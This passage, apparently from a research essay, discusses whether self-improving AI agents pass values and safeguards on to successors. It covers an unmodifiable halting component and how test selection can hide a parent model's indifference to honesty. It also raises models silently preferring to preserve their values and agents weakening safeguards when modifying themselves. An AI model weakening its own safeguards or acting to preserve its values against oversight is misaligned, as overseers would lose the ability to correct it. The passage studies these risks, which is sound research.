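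Zhang and colleagues suggest building principles of this kind into self-improving agents from the start. They expect the hard part to be giving the agent an incentive to keep those principles. One option they mention is a component that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Like a fixed proof checker, this component wouldn't rely on the agent's motives, but someone would still have to design it to remain adequate as the agent became more capable.

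### Separating a parent's preferences from selection

If people and tests decide which successors survive, we can't infer much from the survivors about what their parents would have chosen. Suppose a parent is indifferent to honesty, and half the successors it proposes are honest. The company's tests accept all the honest ones and mistakenly accept a tenth of the others. Out of every 100 proposals, 50 honest successors and 5 dishonest ones are accepted, so the tests raise the honest share from 50% to about 91%. Someone who saw only the accepted successors might wrongly conclude that the parent protects honesty.

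A model might strongly prefer to keep its values and still have no effect on the next model, because nobody let it influence how that model was made. So the lack of visible resistance in a company's series of models isn't good evidence that the models have no such preference.

Records of rejected and low-scoring successors would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive keeps many of its weaker agents, so researchers could check how often parent agents weaken a safeguard when they modify themselves, regardless of which changes the tests later reward. But the parents are instructed to improve a score, and following that instruction may hide preferences they would act on elsewhere.

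Published evaluations also concentrate on capability. Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that revise and reuse their own improvement procedures examine capability gains more directly than whether behavioural constraints survive and people can still intervene effectively. A more direct test of tiling would let a parent system choose between successors with equal scores but different dispositions, and then install the one it picked. Hao and Ho asked models to make such choices, but only in hypothetical scenarios.
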